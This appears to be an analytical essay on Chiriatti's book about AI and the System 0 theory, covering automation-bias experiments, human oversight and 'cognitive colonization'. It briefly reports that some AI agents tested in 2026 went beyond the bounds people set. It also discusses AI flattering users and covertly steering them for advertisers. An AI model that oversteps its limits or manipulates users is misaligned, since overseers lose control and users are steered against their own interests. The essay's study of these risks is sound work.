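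Vicente and Matute suggest that people either needed time to start looking carefully again or had learned a false rule from the labels. They tested the effect over only the next 25 to 40 images, so it may fade within the hour. They also didn't test whether labels from a human colleague would pass on the same bias. Some evidence suggests that AI biases people more than other people do. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, repeated contact with biased AI also made people more biased, and Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues note that this effect was larger than the one people had on each other.

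The experiments support Chiriatti's claim that people accept too much from machines. They do not show how readily people let machines choose between values, which is his deeper worry, because they tested only judgements of fact. Participants who accepted a wrong price for a ball failed to check a calculation, but nobody had to decide how bad a loan default would be or whether first-time borrowers deserve a chance.

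### Who sets the goals?

Chiriatti also uses his claim that people set an AI's goal ("we set it") to answer the fear that machines will choose values for us. He adds that the goal must always be transparent, even if the tool's workings are obscure.

Chiriatti says that people set the goal, but the woman looking for a flat is not one of them. She wants a home, while the company that runs the website may want clicks or fees. People also have to express a goal in a form that software can measure. A company that wants satisfied tenants may train its model on clicks, and the model may then highly rank beautiful flats that were rented out weeks ago, which nobody at the company wanted.

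Software agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to reconcile with the claim because they have to choose intermediate steps. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that some agents tested that year had gone beyond the bounds people set for them. Such incidents show that setting a task does not give people control over every smaller goal an agent pursues along the way. They do not show that the agents had values of their own or were conscious, and an agent can overstep its bounds while carrying out a task that people gave it.

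Chiriatti also says that nature gives people some of their goals, such as reproduction, and that culture gives them others. If so, getting its goals from outside does not distinguish a machine from a person. His remark elsewhere in the essay that humans are "free, responsible, and conscious" offers a better distinction, because a person can question a goal and answer for it afterwards. The claim that people set the goals is therefore more convincing as a demand than as a description of how these systems behave.

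### The remedies, and whether a human check works

According to FBK Magazine, Chiriatti argues in the book for keeping human judgement in the process, a principle known as "human in the loop". He also proposes training in science, technology and the skills that complement AI, as well as public infrastructure for collecting data. International research centres would help countries work together, starting with the environment and public health. He wants companies to appoint managers who know enough about technology to adopt AI well, and he warns against letting innovations become exclusively proprietary.

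Making training data public would help outsiders look for old prejudices in it. A research centre in another country does little to help a loan officer who sees "refuse" on the screen. For that officer, almost everything depends on the human check, and the experiments give reason to doubt that the check will work without help.

Practice alone does not seem to protect people enough. Half of the participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment began without the AI and got only 7 per cent of the difficult images wrong. When the AI's labels appeared, their error rate rose to 37 per cent, the same as for people who had the labels from the start. Forming an opinion first does not reliably protect people either, since everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had answered the questions before hearing any advice.

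Warning people about AI errors works better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some of their 175 participants that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. This group misjudged 13 per cent of the difficult images while the AI was on. People who were told that 80 per cent of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, misjudged 20 per cent, and those told nothing about accuracy misjudged 29 per cent. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only for the later images. In another of their experiments, people who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people without the AI. Vicente and Matute point out that the EU's AI Act requires human supervision in high-impact areas, but that current laws do not define adequate supervision.

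Finding out who had been right helped the most. Jones and colleagues ran an experiment with 420 students, about half of whom talked with an AI. In the last conversation, the AI argued against the correct answer the student had been most confident in. Students who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation gave in 67 per cent of the time to an AI that had always been right before, and 21 per cent of the time to one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance. Students without feedback had resisted wrong answers more often than right ones in the earlier conversations, but they were not clearly warier of the unreliable AI at the end.

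A bank gets this kind of feedback on the loans it grants but not on the ones it refuses, because an applicant who is refused has no chance to repay. A loan officer could therefore approve all of the model's mistaken refusals for years without discovering any of them. The bank could find some by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject and accepting the losses.

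## How was the book received in Italy, and what became of its ideas?

Italian coverage of Chiriatti's ideas has been more about System 0 than about the book. Web searches turn up no critical review from 2021 or 2022, including searches for one in Il Sole 24 Ore, Avvenire and Agenda Digitale. Newspapers often publish reviews only in print or behind a paywall, so this doesn't show whether critics admired the book or ignored it. Chiriatti also recorded a monologue for a web series by Italian Tech, a technology news site.

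### Coverage since 2024

The idea made the news in October 2024, when Chiriatti and four co-authors published a comment on System 0 in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The *Corriere della Sera* ran a long article on their work. According to Il Sussidiario's summary, which does not mention the book, the article compared the effect of the new tools to having one's mind hacked without noticing. In a second news item, Il Sussidiario reported a warning from Giuseppe Riva, a co-author and professor of psychology at the Università Cattolica in Milan, that people who rely too much on AI's results lose their autonomy, especially young people.

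Lampis's May 2025 article in FBK Magazine comes closest to discussing the book, but it summarises the argument without criticising it. She mentions two of the book's proposals that other accounts leave out: bringing computer science and the social sciences closer together in universities, and spreading "no code" tools, which let people build software without programming.

Lampis uses the book to explain a legal duty. Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 2 February 2025 and required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that the people involved had adequate skills. Lampis takes these skills, termed "AI literacy" in the Act, to include awareness of the risks. The European Commission had set no uniform standard, so she asks what the training should contain, who should pay for it and how to tell whether it has worked. This was the duty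 when she wrote, before the EU amended the Act in 2026.

Her question about whether the training works is probably the most important. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students resisted an unreliable AI mainly after they had found out where it had been wrong. A course that only explained how to use the software would not give employees the chance to find this out. Lampis ends by warning readers against the trap of "Incoscienza Artificiale", applying Chiriatti's description of the machine to a danger for its users. Il Sussidiario used the phrase in the same way, so this second meaning seems to come naturally to Italian readers.

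In April 2026, Bandieri (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed Chiriatti for the magazine Divercity. She introduced him as the author of the book but did not ask about it. He told her that whether AI is right more often than a person matters less than "who has the authority to disagree". If an organisation does not accept dissent from its staff, he said, its AI is governing them. This usefully adds to the principle of keeping a human in the loop, because a loan officer who has to justify every decision to override the computer, but no decision to follow it, will probably soon stop overriding it.

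### From a filter to a part of the mind

Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) propose in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* that data-driven AI systems form "a distinct psychological system". It emerges as a person uses many programs and devices, and it differs from person to person. They call it System 0 because it lies beneath System 1 and System 2 and prepares the information that reaches both.

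It is not entirely clear who first thought of System 0. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, Riva traces his interest to an evening in Los Angeles when he and a colleague both looked for a restaurant on Google Maps and their phones showed very different lists. SciTechDaily's *AI's Next Frontier* named Riva and Mario Ubiali as the leaders of the team and Chiriatti as a collaborator, although Chiriatti's name comes first on the comment. But in 2026, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues, who include both Riva and Chiriatti, credited System 0 to "Chiriatti (2021)", presumably the book, although they left it out of their references. Riva may well have noticed the phenomenon himself and taken the name from Chiriatti.

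The comment also changed the idea of System 0. In his English essay, Chiriatti places it between people and reality, like a filter. When the comment came out, Università Cattolica's *Prof. Riva Publishes in Nature* (2024) described search engines and virtual assistants as "actual extensions of the human mind".

That phrase comes from the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* retells their example, in which Inga and Otto both want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that both believed the museum was at that address even before they retrieved it. In their view, Inga's belief was in her brain and Otto's was in his notebook, so the notebook was part of his mind.

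Clark and Chalmers asked whether an outside object does the job that a part of the brain would otherwise do. *System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, for whom the integration of a tool with its user is a matter of degree. It depends on how reliable the tool is, how much the user trusts it and how well it fits that particular person, among other things. Another criterion is transparency, which in this debate usually means that people can use the tool without paying attention to it, as a driver uses the pedals. AI can be transparent in that sense even if it is also what Chiriatti had called a black box, whose results nobody can explain.

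They also describe a paradox in which AI expands what people can do but may narrow their thinking by flattering them and amplifying their biases. Their seven remedies include help that gradually makes people more independent, AI that disagrees with its users productively, and controls that let users see and direct the AI's influence. Most of these remedies are for software designers to carry out, while much of the book's advice, as FBK Magazine reports it, is for governments, companies and schools.

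Outside researchers have had mixed reactions. The Yale philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson told Communications of the ACM that he would prefer a name like "System Beta", to make clear that the activity happens outside human cognition. He added that the extended mind thesis has had little effect on how cognitive scientists work, since few of them model people's notebooks as parts of their minds. His colleague Julian Jara-Ettinger, a psychologist, suggested asking what happens when the supposed part of the mind is removed. Without System 2, people would have a fundamentally different mind, and without writing they could not have invented rockets. He doubted that people who do not use ChatGPT are fundamentally different from those who do.

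Elizabeth Churchill, a specialist in human–computer interaction, was more enthusiastic. She compared System 0 to signals from the body, such as hunger or pain, that affect a decision before any thinking starts. The comparison is helpful because it does not require AI to be part of anyone's mind. The idea has also reached education research. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) reports discussions in which participants considered whether AI is a System 0 and worried that developers' design choices could leave people open to manipulation.

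### Three levels

The definition of System 0 has also changed. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) extends it to all external supports for thinking, including media and older technologies. In 2026, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues excluded newspapers and television because they do not adjust to each user. The narrower definition is more useful, since a category that includes both Otto's notebook and ChatGPT does not distinguish what is new about ChatGPT.

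They define System 0 at three levels. At the computational level, it is software that learns from a person's behaviour, arranges information before the person starts to deliberate, and keeps adjusting. At the psychological level, people rely on it so habitually that they experience its output as their own thinking. At the epistemic level, which concerns knowledge, it filters and ranks what people will learn about before they have formed a question. A complete System 0 meets all three descriptions. Existing products meet them to different degrees, and some AI does not qualify at all.

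In the earlier example of the woman looking for a flat, the website works at the computational level when it learns from her clicks, and at the epistemic level when it chooses which flats to show on its first page. It reaches the psychological level only if she stops thinking "these are the flats the website suggests" and thinks "these are the flats".

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues give the example of drivers who treat the route on their phone as simply the way to get there. They cite research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation were worse at finding their way without it. They also describe people who used AI suggestions in their emails and had trouble telling the suggested phrases from their own. A more speculative example is a watch that tells its wearer "you are tired" before they have thought about it.

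The paper Chiriatti co-authored in June 2026 treats AI as part of its users' minds, whereas in the book he warns about a tool that stands between people and the world. Keeping a human in the loop makes sense if the human and the machine are separate, so that one can check the other. If the software is already part of how a loan officer thinks, it also influences the officer's check. Chiriatti seems to use both views, since he told Bandieri in April 2026, two months before the paper, that AI is an artefact that people design and use.

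The claim in the book's title, that AI lacks awareness, has also become less important to the theory. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues still find it reasonable to say that AI does not understand its outputs, and they note that the "0" was meant partly to mark this difference from Systems 1 and 2. But they call the question contested and set it aside because their argument does not depend on it. They are right that it doesn't, since a website that keeps most flats off its first page affects the woman's choice in the same way whether or not it understands what a flat is.

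### Thinkframes

System 0 has two rivals. One is Shaw and Nave's "System 3", an artificial reasoner outside the brain that people consult. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that much AI now works in the background, before anyone consults it. The other is Thinkframes, an idea that Branda introduced and Cassinadri developed. As their rivals describe them, Thinkframes are shared environments, shaped by AI, that guide what whole populations notice and how they interpret it. A social network, with its recommendations, moderation and page design, is an example. The main danger is that everyone comes to interpret things the same way.

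The disagreement follows an older one in cognitive science. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of the extended mind count some of a person's surroundings as literal parts of the mind, while supporters of "embedded" cognition accept that surroundings affect thinking but deny that they are part of it. System 0 belongs to the extended camp and thinkframes to the embedded one.

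Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that the image of a shared environment does not capture how closely AI adapts to each user. They cite a study in which people who used AI for creative tasks produced more polished but more similar work. Their explanation is that each person has a separate System 0, but all of these were trained on similar data and towards similar goals, so they lead people to similar ideas. That is plausible, but a supporter of Thinkframes would expect the same result, so the finding is not evidence for one theory over the other.

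### Cognitive colonization

The most original idea in the 2026 paper is "cognitive colonization", in which goals designed by outsiders become part of how a person thinks. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues set four conditions. First, the system has become part of the person's mind, so that the person adopts its results as their own judgements. Second, outsiders set the direction in which it pushes the person. Third, the person would not endorse that direction on reflection. Fourth, the person cannot see that direction. The third condition is the only normative one, and it is the reason the other three are a problem.

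Suppose the website ranks flats by the fees that landlords pay. The woman comes to think of the top ones as the best flats in the city, would object if she knew about the fees, and has no way to find out. If she knew and did not mind, the third and fourth conditions would fail and there would be no colonization. Riva told Communications of the ACM about a similar worry, that AI companies might take advertisers' money to steer users without telling them. In 2026 he, Chiriatti and their two co-authors on the paper also published an article on AI, consumer attention and the future of brand strategy, so marketers may be learning from System 0 too.

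The authors concede that colonization is still a theoretical construct that no one has cleanly isolated in an experiment. Their best evidence is Vicente and Matute's finding that people kept making an AI's mistakes after it was gone. But a textbook can also leave a student with a false rule after she has closed it, and few people would call the textbook part of her mind. The authors also count the opposite result, such as drivers losing an ability when they lose their phones, as a sign of integration. Both can be true, but it is then hard to say what result would count against the theory. The authors do suggest withdrawing AI under controlled conditions and measuring how far people's performance falls and how much the fall surprises them, which is close to Jara-Ettinger's test.

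They also raise a problem for their own view. They had criticised Shaw and Nave for saying that people "surrender" to what is supposed to be a system of the mind, because people do not surrender to themselves. But if System 0 is part of a person, how can it threaten that person from within?

They answer that a part of the mind threatens a person when it regularly produces results the person would reject on reflection. System 1 already does this. Someone who sincerely believes in equal treatment may have an automatic bias against some job applicants, and that bias is still their own. This answer handles the apparent contradiction well enough, but it makes System 0 look like one more source of bias, so the authors need another reason to speak of colonization.

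They distinguish what is native to a mind from what has joined it. System 1 developed with the person's body and history, while System 0 came from outside and can keep serving goals the person never chose. They compare System 0 to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by a different route. The comparison is odd, because naturalised citizens do not normally govern on behalf of a foreign power. They say AI would not be native even to a child who grew up with it, because being native depends on what a thing is made of, and only what the biological brain does qualifies.

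This definition conflicts with their best evidence. The bias that Vicente and Matute's participants kept after the AI was gone existed only in their brains, so it was native and not colonization. One possible reply is that a bias is foreign if it came from outside the person. But then the prejudices people pick up from their parents would also be foreign, and System 1 is full of those.
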